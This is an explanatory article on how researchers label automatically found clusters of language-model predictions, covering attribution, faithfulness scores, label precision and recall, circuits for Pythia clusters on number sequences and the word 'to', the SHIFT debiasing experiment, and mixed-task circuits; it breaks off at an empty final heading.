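# Working out what an automatically found cluster of examples represents

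## What it means to say what a cluster represents

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Training on a large body of text sets the rules by which those numbers change, so nobody writes them by hand. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover these rules from the trained network, and they call the internal computation that turns an input into an output a mechanism.

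Most studies in the field begin with a task a person chooses, such as addition. Researchers collect examples of the task and look for the mechanism behind them, which assumes that the model processes the examples alike because a person sees them as alike. An algorithm can instead group examples into clusters by the similarity of some trace of how the model processed them. Someone then has to label each cluster with a short phrase, such as "plural subjects" or "the next number in a list". Whether the label is right depends on what the algorithm compared and what the label is supposed to describe.

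### One prediction, taken apart

The next word after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", not "is", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is singular. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced how pythia-1b, an openly available model with 16 layers, gets this right. The parts of the model that matter here are neurons and attention heads. A neuron has an activation at each word position, a number that is high on some inputs and low on others. An attention head carries information between positions, so it can bring the fact that "keys" is plural forward to "cabinet", where the model has to predict a verb.

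Measuring what a part contributes to an outcome requires expressing the outcome as a number. Yao and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. On their test sentences it averages 3.48, or odds of roughly 32 to 1 for the right verb. The **gradient** is the rate at which this number changes when a neuron's activation changes very slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives an **attribution score**, an estimate of how much the neuron contributed to a single output. In an invented example, a neuron with an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6, so removing it should lower the outcome number by about 0.6.

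An attribution score may not match the actual effect of changing a neuron's activation, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the slope at one point and the network is nonlinear. Activation patching measures the effect directly, by copying one part's activation from a run on a contrasting text, here "The key to the cabinet", into the original run and recording the change (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). But patching takes a separate run for every part, and pythia-1b has more than 131,000 neurons at each word position. Attribution can score all of them with a single backward pass through the network. Because these scores are approximate, Yao and colleagues use attribution to generate hypotheses, which they then test by intervening.

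**Ablation** is one such intervention: removing or replacing the activity of a part to see what changes. Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average activity over many texts, which removes anything specific to the current text. After scoring and some hand-picking and pruning, Yao and colleagues had 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They are highly active on plural nouns, and about as active on singular nouns as on words that are not nouns. The head carries the result forward, and the other eight neurons act on the choice of verb. Mean-ablating all nineteen parts cut the average outcome from 3.48 to 0.76, or from odds of 32:1 to about 2:1. A **circuit** is a subset of parts and connections, like this one, that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour.

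Many neurons are active on several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to name. Researchers therefore often work with **features**, units of internal activity that they hope are easier to name. A **sparse autoencoder** is a small extra network that approximates a layer's activity as a sum of directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and most are unused on any given text. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained dictionaries with 64 times as many directions as the original activity had dimensions. In the small model pythia-70m, they found features that track whether a subject is plural and features that promote the matching verb. The approximation lost between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the original activity. A transcoder is a similar network that approximates a layer's output from its input. It is not settled whether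 either kind of network is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached near-perfect results on verb agreement with about 200 ordinary neurons, after changing where in the layer they read the neurons and how they scored them.

**Steering** means strengthening or weakening chosen activity and observing how the output changes. For the cabinet sentence, one could set the activations of the ten plural neurons to zero and see whether "is" becomes more likely relative to "are". Arora and colleagues did this with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They sorted 23 neurons by hand into six supernodes, with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". A **supernode** is a group of features or neurons that an analyst treats as playing one role. When they suppressed the "Texas" supernode, the model answered with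 the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" supernode left the top answer unchanged, although its name seems as reasonable as the others.

### Faithfulness

Ablating a circuit tests whether the model needs it. The complementary test keeps the circuit, ablates everything else, and asks how much of the behaviour is left. The usual measure is the faithfulness score, in the form given by Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*:

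f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one, typically as the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and "empty" is the model with every part ablated. Suppose the right answer is "are", the wrong one is "is", and m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model, and 3.3 for the circuit alone. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 excludes the difference that exists even without the circuit.

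The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it is not a percentage, though people tend to read it as one. It goes above 1 if the circuit alone does better than the full model, which can happen when the circuit omits parts that work against the right answer, as some of the eight late neurons in pythia-1b appear to do. It goes below 0 if the circuit does worse than no circuit at all. In the example, an m(C) of 0.15 gives a score of −0.1. Researchers commonly enlarge a circuit until f reaches about 0.8.

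Because m is an average over a dataset, f doesn't show how the behaviour is spread across examples. A score of 0.8 could mean 0.8 on every example, or 1.0 on half and 0.6 on the other half.

### Choosing what to cluster by

A clustering algorithm needs a list of numbers for each example. These can be another model's encoding of the text's meaning, the activations inside the model under study, gradients, or the attribution scores of the model's parts on that example. Marks and colleagues tried versions of all of these except the text encoding, for neurons and for features.

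The unfinished texts "The keys to the cabinet", "The senators from the state" and "She locked the cabinet with the" can be grouped differently depending on what the clustering compares. Clustering by meaning would put the two about cabinets together. Clustering by attribution to the next word should instead pair the first two, because neurons that respond to plurals matter to both predictions, while predicting "key" after the third text depends on other neurons. Clustering by activations could produce either grouping, because activations reflect whatever the model has computed about a text, including its topic, whether or not the next word depends on it.

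Gradients in this setting are usually slopes with respect to the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, rather than its activations. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) computed for each example how the model's error on the next word would change with every parameter, then grouped examples whose gradients pointed in similar directions. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, that module's parameters should have similar, non-zero gradients on both, and parameters elsewhere should have gradients near zero. They call this a proxy for mechanistic similarity and acknowledge that it is crude. The method assumes that one skill accounts for each prediction, which they think is probably unrealistic. A cluster also supplies examples for further study without explaining the mechanism.

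Choosing to cluster by meaning or by attribution limits what a cluster can reveal. If a model answers questions on one topic in two different ways, clustering by meaning will show one group, unless the two ways happen to go with different wording. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) compared the two approaches on answers that a model had generated. Groups that were well separated by meaning could be poorly separated by attribution, and vice versa. This favours attribution when the goal is to study the mechanism, but attribution methods can disagree. Li and Subramani scored the same parts on the same examples with two standard attribution methods and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36, so two teams could both cluster by attribution and start from rather different data.

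### Three questions about one cluster

One can ask what a cluster's examples have in common, what the model does on them, and whether it does the same thing on all of them. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others, but readers tend to treat a label that describes what the examples have in common as an answer to all three.

A label can fit every text in a cluster without showing how the model makes its prediction. Suppose a cluster consists of texts like "The keys to the cabinets", each followed by "are". The label "plural subject" fits all of them, but the model could predict "are" either by finding the subject and checking its number or by copying the number of the nearest noun. It might also do the first on some texts and the second on others. Only texts in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, such as "The keys to the cabinet", can separate the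 two mechanisms. If the cluster contains none, reading it more carefully will not help. Copying the nearest noun is a plausible mechanism, because the agreement mistakes that the fully trained pythia-1b still makes occur when the noun between the subject and the verb differs in number from the subject.

Evidence that the same mechanism handles different examples has to come from interventions on varied examples. Yao and colleagues found their circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, like the one about the cabinet. Ablating it removed between 67 and 86 per cent of the model's preference for the right verb on three other sentence structures, and 73 per cent on natural sentences from Wikipedia, so these sentences share a good part of the mechanism. However, the circuit failed on their sentences with an added adverb, and they do not regard it as the whole mechanism even for the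 sentences where it works. "Subject-verb agreement" therefore describes the behaviour correctly but is somewhat too broad as a name for this circuit.

Whether a model does "the same thing" on different examples also depends on how finely one divides the model into parts. Li and Subramani took six tasks and five models, and for each example selected the top tenth of the model's parts by attribution score. They then measured what share of these parts recurred in at least half of the task's examples. The median was 88.6 per cent when the parts were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, but 3.9 per cent when they were individual neurons. One could therefore report from the same experiment either that a model does the same thing on nearly every example or that it hardly ever does.

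The recurring blocks were largely the same for every task, which makes the high figure less reassuring. With the same attribution method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. The low figure may exaggerate the variety, because two addition problems contain different numbers, and some of the neurons that differ between them presumably handle the numbers rather than the addition.

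### Precision and recall of a label

Even a label meant only to describe the examples can sound right but be wrong in a way that reading the cluster won't reveal. Recall and precision can reveal such errors. **Recall** is the share of the cluster that fits the label. **Precision** is the share of all examples fitting the label that belong to the cluster.

A label can fit most of a cluster and still be far too broad. Suppose a cluster of 40 texts has the proposed label "plural subject", and 36 of them fit. Recall is 36/40, or 90 per cent, so the label will look right to anyone who reads only the cluster. But if 54 texts outside the cluster also have plural subjects, only 36 of the 90 texts that fit the label are in the cluster, and precision is 40 per cent. Perhaps what distinguishes the cluster is a plural subject with a phrase between it and the verb, and the 54 outside texts lack that phrase.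 A label can also be too narrow. "Plural subject that names a tool" might fit 10 of the 40 texts and none outside, for a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 25 per cent.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) makes the same point about labels for single neurons. In its example, a neuron is active on pictures of pets, and the six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall, as does the correct label "pet", and "dog" has perfect precision. A measure that counts both kinds of error scores "pet" above both "animal" and "dog". One such measure divides the number of examples that are in the cluster and fit the label by the number that are in the cluster, fit the label, or both. For the 40 texts this gives 36/94, or 0.38. The paper also shows that a very common check measures only recall. In this check, people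 look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label describes them. Reading a cluster's members to see whether the label fits them also measures only recall.

Precision, unlike recall, depends on which texts outside the cluster are searched. If that pool were twice as large and of the same kind, about 108 outside texts would fit the label, and precision would fall to 25 per cent with no change in the label or the cluster. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the pool.

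### Two routes to a label

Rai and colleagues cluster examples by attribution and look for a circuit in each cluster. They say one can work out what a cluster represents by inspecting its examples or interpreting its circuit.

Inspecting examples is quick and needs no access to the model once the clusters exist. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the weaknesses of a similar method, which names a part of a model from the inputs that activate it most. The evidence is correlational, and people can easily project familiar concepts onto a model that may be using unfamiliar ones. The method also yields plausible descriptions for arbitrarily chosen directions in a model's activity, so a plausible description is weak evidence that there was anything to describe. When Marks and colleagues had machine learning researchers describe features, the annotators often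 named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammar, such as the fact that the words were plural nouns. The same habit would lead people to misdescribe a cluster built around verb agreement.

Interpreting the circuit gets closer to what the model does, but it takes so much labour that researchers tend to interpret a less complete circuit. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons for a single question about Dallas and kept the 23 with the most meaningful descriptions. For subject-verb agreement in sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues chose a circuit of 86 nodes, small enough to annotate by hand. Its faithfulness was 0.21, so even a good account of it covers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

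The two routes are also not fully independent. Interpreting a circuit requires a description of each neuron or feature in it, and those descriptions usually come from reading the texts on which the neuron or feature is active. Arora and colleagues used descriptions that a language model had written and an earlier project had selected by how well they predicted when each neuron would be active. The effects of a neuron or feature are a separate source of evidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes describing a part by what activates it from describing it by what happens afterwards, prefers descriptions that do both, and treats every description as a hypothesis until it has predicted something. A description can be used to predict the results of ablation or steering. For example, if a cluster's label is "plural subject", suppressing the plural neurons should make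 the model's predictions worse inside the cluster and leave most others unchanged.

Sometimes neither route produces a phrase. Rai and colleagues leave open what to do with clusters that "resist human-legible description". An algorithm set to find 400 clusters will return 400 whether or not the model has 400 distinct ways of working, so the members of a cluster that nobody can describe may have nothing in common. Or they may share a mechanism that nobody has a word for. In that case, interventions could show that the model does the same thing on all of them before anyone can say what it does.

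## Gradient clusters in Pythia: what the examples suggested and the circuits showed

As language models grow, their average error falls smoothly, yet some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* explains this by proposing that a model learns many small skills, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks, and that the smooth curve averages over many small jumps. If this is right, it should be possible to list the quanta. Michaud and colleagues wrote a clustering algorithm, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, to begin that list.

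Marks and colleagues, including Michaud, later reused the clustering and computed a circuit for each cluster. They describe two clusters in detail. Each looked like a single skill to a reader, but its circuit suggested that the model had more than one way to reach the answer.

### From a token's loss to a cluster

The algorithm sorts individual predictions, each consisting of one token in a document and the text before it. The model's loss on a prediction is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A loss of 0.1 nats means P was about 0.90, and a loss of zero would mean P was 1.

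For each prediction, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, one number per parameter, and joins these numbers into a single vector, g. Michaud and colleagues include only the parameters of the attention heads and of the layers that hold the neurons. They leave out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and vectors back to tokens, because gradients there may reflect which tokens went in and came out more than the computation in between.

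The algorithm then divides each vector by its length, so that only its direction counts. The cosine similarity of predictions i and j is the dot product of the two shortened vectors:

C(i, j) = ĝ(i) · ĝ(j)

It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Spectral clustering, the next step, needs similarities that are never negative, so the algorithm converts each cosine into an angular similarity between 0 and 1. Marks and colleagues give the conversion as

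Ĉ(i, j) = 1 − arccos(C(i, j)) / π

Suppose the gradient for "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" has a cosine of 0.5 with the gradient for "are" after "The senators from the state". The angle between them is 60 degrees, a third of 180, so their angular similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Perpendicular gradients have an angular similarity of 0.5, so even unrelated predictions count as fairly similar, and a cluster shows up as a patch of higher values against that background.

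Spectral clustering treats the predictions as points in a network, with Ĉ as the strength of the link between each pair. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each point a few coordinates, so that strongly linked points end up close together. K-means then sorts the points into k groups. The researcher chooses k. The procedure places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Every prediction goes into exactly one cluster, even if it resembles nothing else in the data.

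### Ten thousand easy predictions

Comparing 10,000 predictions means comparing about 50 million pairs of very long vectors. Michaud and colleagues therefore used the smallest model in the Pythia family, which has 19 million parameters outside its token tables, and the comparison still took a few hours on one graphics processor. They drew the 10,000 tokens from the test portion of The Pile, a large public collection of text, using only tokens that the model predicted with a loss under 0.1 nats.

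They had two reasons for this cut-off. If a model can't predict a token, it has no working mechanism for that token, so the token can't be grouped with others by mechanism. They also suspected that very easy predictions were more likely to depend on a single skill. The drawback is that the clusters include only tokens that a very small model predicts with near certainty.

They also tried to remove cases of induction, where the next token completes a three-token sequence that has already occurred in the same text. Earlier work had traced this kind of copying to particular attention heads. Copied tokens were common enough to crowd out other skills, and early experiments indicated that the algorithm did not reliably put them in the same cluster. This failure is rather awkward because induction is one of the best-documented mechanisms in language models, and so a natural test of whether the algorithm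 can detect one. Two predictions can apparently share a mechanism without having similar gradients, perhaps because the gradient depends too much on which token the model is copying.

With k set to 400, a cluster has 25 members on average. Michaud and colleagues read the clusters to work out what they represented, and found that many, but not all, showed some coherent behaviour. In most clusters the model predicted the same token throughout, usually for the same reason each time. The best evidence that the algorithm did more than group predictions by token is a cluster in which the predicted tokens differ. Its texts all contain a numerical sequence, which the model continues with the next number.

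The same exercise on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories used a looser cut-off of 1 bit, which corresponds to a probability of at least one half. Some of the resulting clusters are easy to interpret. In one, the model predicts "time" after "Once upon a". In another, it predicts a comma after an opening phrase such as "A few moments later". A third is harder to label. In one of its texts, a girl who has asked about a sunflower later rides her bike past it, and the model predicts "sun", the first piece of "sunflower". In another, a boy who has got his wagon back puts it away, and the model predicts "wagon". The paper suggests that this cluster involves predicting the correct noun when the story has mentioned it before. That describes the texts well enough, but these examples don't show whether the model is keeping track of what the story is about or just repeating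 a recent noun.

The paper doesn't count the coherent clusters, so we can't tell what fraction "many" represents. It also doesn't report how often a label fits texts outside its cluster, so the labels' precision is unknown. Michaud and colleagues chose to use 400 clusters, but say it is unclear in advance how many to ask for. A different number would have produced broader or narrower groups, which would presumably need different labels.

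### One skill per prediction

Putting each prediction in exactly one cluster makes sense if each prediction depends on exactly one skill. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions "monogenic", a term from genetics, and call predictions that depend on several skills "polygenic". They also have evidence that most predictions are polygenic. They measured the loss on individual tokens in Pythia models ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. If a prediction depends on one skill, its loss should drop once, at the size where models first acquire that skill. This happened for some tokens, but for most the loss fell at several sizes.

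This evidence is indirect. It depends on skills being discrete and on a larger model having all the skills of a smaller one, plus new ones. The researchers had only one training run at each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise. Still, their results give little support to the assumption the clustering relies on, except perhaps for the very easy tokens they selected.

Polygenic predictions, which draw on several skills, make clusters hard to label. The gradient of such a prediction mixes traces of these skills, but the algorithm must assign it to a single cluster. For example, predicting "4" after "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3" and then "Step" plausibly requires both detecting that the list repeats a word before each number and continuing the number sequence from 3 to 4. A cluster of such predictions could be labeled with either skill or with the combination.

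The researchers also ran the algorithm on an artificial problem where the single-skill assumption holds by design. They trained a small network on 500 subtasks. Each input contains a flag for one subtask and a string of 100 bits, and the network must determine whether the sum of the three bits assigned to that subtask is odd or even. Gradients from the same subtask were more alike, on average, than gradients from different subtasks. This is decent evidence that gradient similarity tracks shared computation when the computations are separate.

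Even there, the clusters did not reproduce the subtasks exactly. Some subtasks were by design much more common than others, and their frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of −1.4. Ranked by size, the clusters followed an exponent of about −1.1, presumably because the algorithm split some subtasks and merged others. If the algorithm makes such errors on a problem with a known answer, we should expect at least as many on natural text.

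Michaud and colleagues call the method "neither very principled nor scalable". To learn the mechanisms, someone still had to examine the model's internal computation on a cluster's examples.

### A circuit for every cluster

Marks and colleagues did this for thousands of clusters in Pythia-70M, the same small architecture, named for its 70 million parameters, most of them in the token tables. They tried several inputs to the clustering. For parameter gradients, they used up to 100,000 predictions. This was too many for spectral clustering, so they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers by random projection and ran k-means on the result. For activations and attribution scores, they used spectral clustering on 8,192 predictions. They don't say which input produced the two clusters they describe in detail, so those clusters may not be based on parameter gradients.

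The circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features. Marks and colleagues also include an error term, an extra node for the part of a layer's activity that the autoencoder misses. The features and error term add up exactly to the layer's activity, so one can score them like any other parts of the model.

For each prediction in a cluster, the outcome number m is the loss on the correct next token. The effect of a feature is the change in m when its activation a goes to zero:

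effect = m(with a set to 0) − m(as normal)

A positive effect means that the prediction gets worse without the feature. Marks and colleagues estimate this effect with an attribution score, here the slope of m times the change in activation, 0 − a. This estimate can be wrong if the slope changes as the activation falls. In an invented example, a feature has an activation of 2.0, where the slope is only −0.05 because the model is already almost certain. The estimate is then −0.05 × −2.0, or 0.1 nats. If the slope averages −0.4 between 2.0 and zero, the better estimate is 0.8 nats. They therefore average the slope over ten points. They found that the single-slope estimate was generally accurate for features, but too low in the earliest parts of the model.

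They then add up each feature's scores over all the token positions in a text, average the totals over the cluster, and keep the features whose average exceeds a threshold. A similar calculation scores the connections between features. The result is a sparse feature circuit for the cluster, which usually also includes some error terms that nobody can interpret directly.

To label a feature, an analyst looks at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. In a separate exercise, Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to describe features and neurons in this way and rate how interpretable they were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, randomly chosen features 52.8, and features from a circuit for subject-verb agreement 62.3. A high rating means that people found a feature easy to describe, but their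 description could still be wrong.

### Cluster 382: the next number

Cluster 382 contains texts in which the model continues a sequence. In one, a list of installation instructions, "Step" has just appeared for the fourth time and the next token is 4. Another contains an array in program code that counts up from 1. A reader would label this cluster "incrementing a sequence", much like the number cluster that Michaud and colleagues found.

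In the circuit, early features respond to particular number tokens, such as "3", and somewhat later ones respond to the same number in other forms, such as "iii" and "Three". Two kinds of features do the incrementing. Some, in an attention layer about halfway through the model, are general and continue many different sequences of numbers and letters. Others, which Marks and colleagues call narrow induction features, each work for only one number. One recognises the pattern "A3 … A", where A stands for whatever came just before the 3, such as "Chapter" or "Step". When A appears again, this feature brings the 3 forward, and a succession feature then turns it into a 4. A separate narrow feature works for 7. Near the end of the model, the most active feature is specific to going from 3 to 4 in lists where the same string precedes every item.

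"Incrementing a sequence" is still a fair description of the behaviour, but it leaves out how the model finds the number to increment, which depends partly on a repeated word and on features tied to individual numbers. The paper doesn't report a test of this difference, but one could be done by ablating the narrow feature for 3. If the circuit is right, this should mostly harm predictions on lists that have reached 3, whereas it should harm all the cluster's predictions roughly equally if the label fully describes the mechanism.

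Marks and colleagues describe the circuit as a union of distinct mechanisms, which seems a little strong for cluster 382. The narrow induction feature supplies a number and the succession feature then adds one to it, so they could also be called two steps of a single mechanism. The number of mechanisms depends on how one divides up the model, as it did when Li and Subramani compared whole blocks of neurons with individual neurons. The circuit does show that the cluster depends on several separable abilities, which a reader could not learn from the texts.

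### Cluster 475: the word "to"

The case for two mechanisms is stronger in cluster 475, where the model always predicts "to" before a verb. Its texts include "whether the defendant should be allowed to", "he would like Britain to" and "Reader bloggers are asked to". A casual reader would see the same construction in all three, an infinitive that completes the meaning of an earlier verb.

Marks and colleagues found that the model first detects verbs that often take such an infinitive, such as "remember" and "require". The circuit then has two branches. Features in one branch are active on words that an infinitive can follow directly: present-tense verbs, participles, and adjectives like "excited" in "They were excited to". Features in the other branch are active on a noun or pronoun between the verb and the infinitive, like "us" in "They asked us to". The branches remain partly separate until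 the last layer, where both raise the probability of "to".

A reader who knows about the two branches can see them in the examples. In "allowed to" and "asked to" the infinitive directly follows a participle, while in "like Britain to" a noun comes between the verb and the infinitive. But the texts differ in many other ways too, and without the circuit a reader can't tell which differences affect the model's computation. For example, "allowed" and "asked" differ in meaning, and the circuit gives no sign that this matters. An analyst who split the cluster by grammar before seeing the circuit would have been guessing, even if the guess was right.

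The feature labels raise a smaller doubt. One label refers to words that come before infinitive objects, but the texts displayed for the circuit's features include "According to" and "This infection leads to", where "to" is a preposition and a noun will follow. At least one feature therefore seems to promote "to" after any word that commonly takes it, and a label that mentions infinitives would be too narrow for it. It may have been given the narrower label because it appeared in a cluster about infinitives.

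It remains unclear whether different examples in the cluster use different branches, because the circuit is an average over the whole cluster. Removing one feature might add 2.0 nats to the loss on a quarter of the examples and nothing on the rest, while removing another adds 0.5 nats on every example. Both features would have an average effect of 0.5, pass the threshold of 0.25 for this cluster, and look the same in the circuit. It seems likely that "like Britain to" depends mostly on the noun branch and "allowed to" on the other, but confirming this would require separate scores for the two kinds of example. Rai and colleagues later split the examples of a known task by attribution before looking for circuits.

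Circuits can also show that a model handles two categories in much the same way, even if they look different to people. Marks and colleagues computed one agreement circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase, like "The secretaries near the cars", and another for sentences with a relative clause, like "The athlete that the managers like". Grammarians treat these as different structures, but the two circuits shared over 85 per cent of their features, and in many cases the same features detected both kinds of phrase. A label that mentioned relative clauses would be needlessly specific for most of the relative-clause circuit, whereas "predicting 'to'" is too general for cluster 475.

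### Acting on the labels: SHIFT

It is easy to write a plausible description of a feature, so Marks and colleagues looked for a task in which wrong descriptions would have consequences. They used short professional biographies of nurses and professors. In their training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could learn to recognise gender instead of profession without making any extra mistakes. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations for these biographies and tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors.

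Their method is called Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). They computed a circuit of 67 features for the classifier and judged by hand whether each feature was relevant to telling nurses from professors. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they marked it irrelevant. Another was active on "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant and set them to zero. They made these judgements without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors.

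The table below shows the results on the balanced set. The gender column gives how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Pythia-70M classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
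| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| 55 features judged irrelevant ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the biased set | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Ablating randomly chosen features did nothing, so the improvement came from the human choices. An automatic selection had the unfair advantage of using the balanced labels to find the 55 features with the largest effect on gender. It matched the human choices' 88.5 per cent accuracy on profession but reached only 62.9 per cent on the worst group. In a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the researchers judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant. Removing these lowered the gender score from 81.9 to 51.5 per cent but left accuracy on profession at only 76.0 per cent, so the ablation evidently damaged something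 useful as well. Retraining on the same biased set then raised accuracy on profession to 95.0 per cent.

The researchers had planned to run the same procedure with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The neurons in the table were selected automatically, and they did worse because the ones that mattered most for gender also helped with profession. In the paper, "neuron" means any single coordinate of a layer's activity, including the outputs of attention and the running total that the layers pass along. Arora and colleagues later got much better results on verb agreement by reading neurons at a different point, so the comparison is stronger evidence against these particular neurons than against neurons in general.

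A later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task was too easy to show much. Ten of the 55 features came from the autoencoder at the very start of the model, where the activity represents little more than which token is present. Ablating only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6 per cent, close to the 88.5 per cent from ablating all 55. The critique also reports a cruder method that uses no features, which is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training. A classifier trained on an early layer then reached 93.7 per cent. The critique attributes these results to the dataset and does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

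SHIFT has a real advantage over deleting words, which works only if someone already knows that gender is the problem, because a person reading the circuit could discover it. But the critique does limit what the experiment shows about labels. Many of the features in the circuit simply detect gendered pronouns or names, and it's hard to go wrong in describing a feature that is active on "she". The judgement was also coarse. Someone who mistook a feature for female names for one about family life would still have marked it irrelevant, and the classifier would have improved just as much. The features in cluster 475 are harder to describe, because an analyst must notice that a feature is active on nouns of one grammatical kind and not another. SHIFT provides little evidence that people get such descriptions right, and Marks and colleagues themselves found that annotators tend to miss grammar.

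### Thousands of circuits without labels

Marks and colleagues put all their clusters and circuits on a public website. They annotated the circuits for clusters 382 and 475 by hand and left the thousands of others unlabelled. They call evaluating the clusters and circuits "an important open problem", and add that labels may vary with the annotator and the task of interest. They give faithfulness scores for their agreement circuits but not for the two annotated ones, so it is unclear how much of the model's success on "Step 4" or "allowed to" comes from the labelled features and how much from features below the threshold or the unreadable error terms.

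It is also unclear how typical the two clusters are. The authors chose them as examples, and both involve behaviour that linguists or earlier interpretability researchers already had words for. Most clusters that read like one skill may split in the same way, or most may have a single mechanism. Finding out would mean labelling a random sample of the circuits, feature by feature. The amount of manual work involved is one reason later researchers have tried to have language models write the descriptions.

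## Clusters inside a known task: data-driven circuit discovery

A circuit averaged over a cluster, like those for clusters 382 and 475, can't show whether the model uses it in the same way on all the examples. Rai and colleagues studied this problem on tasks whose prompts they had written themselves, so they knew what kinds of examples they had.

The experiments used four tasks. In indirect object identification, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In entity binding, it reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must complete "Box D contains the". The other two tasks are addition and sequence completion, where the model continues a repeating list of names. The models were GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and the much larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only Llama was accurate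 enough at addition to be included for that task, and GPT-2 was also left out of entity binding because it was too inaccurate.

### Two tasks in one circuit

The circuits in these experiments consist of edges, which are connections between attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. To ablate an edge, the researchers replace its value with the one it has on a corrupted prompt, such as one asking about a box that isn't in the list. For each example, an attribution method called EAP-IG estimates the effect of ablating each edge. The researchers average these estimates over the dataset and keep the top 5 per cent of edges.

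They found one circuit from 600 addition prompts, one from 600 entity-binding prompts, and one from 300 of each. The table gives the faithfulness of each circuit in Llama on new prompts from each task.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

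The addition circuit is worse than useless on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit is not much better on addition, so the two tasks presumably rely on different mechanisms. But the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28 per cent are in both single-task circuits, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. The mixture circuit looks like the two circuits combined rather than a third mechanism that handles both tasks.

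Averaging allows this, as it could in cluster 475. An edge that matters only for addition keeps half its average score when the mixture is scored, which can be enough to keep it in the circuit. Llama has about a million edges, and a circuit with 5 per cent of them is evidently large enough to include most of what both tasks need.

The same thing happened with EAP-IG in all ten combinations of model and task pair. In GPT-2, the circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on indirect objects, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. With EAP, a cruder attribution method, the effect appeared in seven of nine combinations. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was more or less an addition circuit. In the other, the two single-task circuits worked fairly well on each other's prompts. Mixing can therefore occur without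 showing up in the faithfulness score, but it doesn't always occur.

If a clustering algorithm had put Llama's addition and entity-binding prompts in one cluster, the cluster's circuit would have passed the usual faithfulness test. So a faithful circuit is no evidence that a cluster has only one mechanism. An average score can also hide other failures. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that a GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects, with a faithfulness of 0.96, reproduces 99.5 per cent of the model's correct answers but only 15 per cent of its errors.

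### Variants of one task

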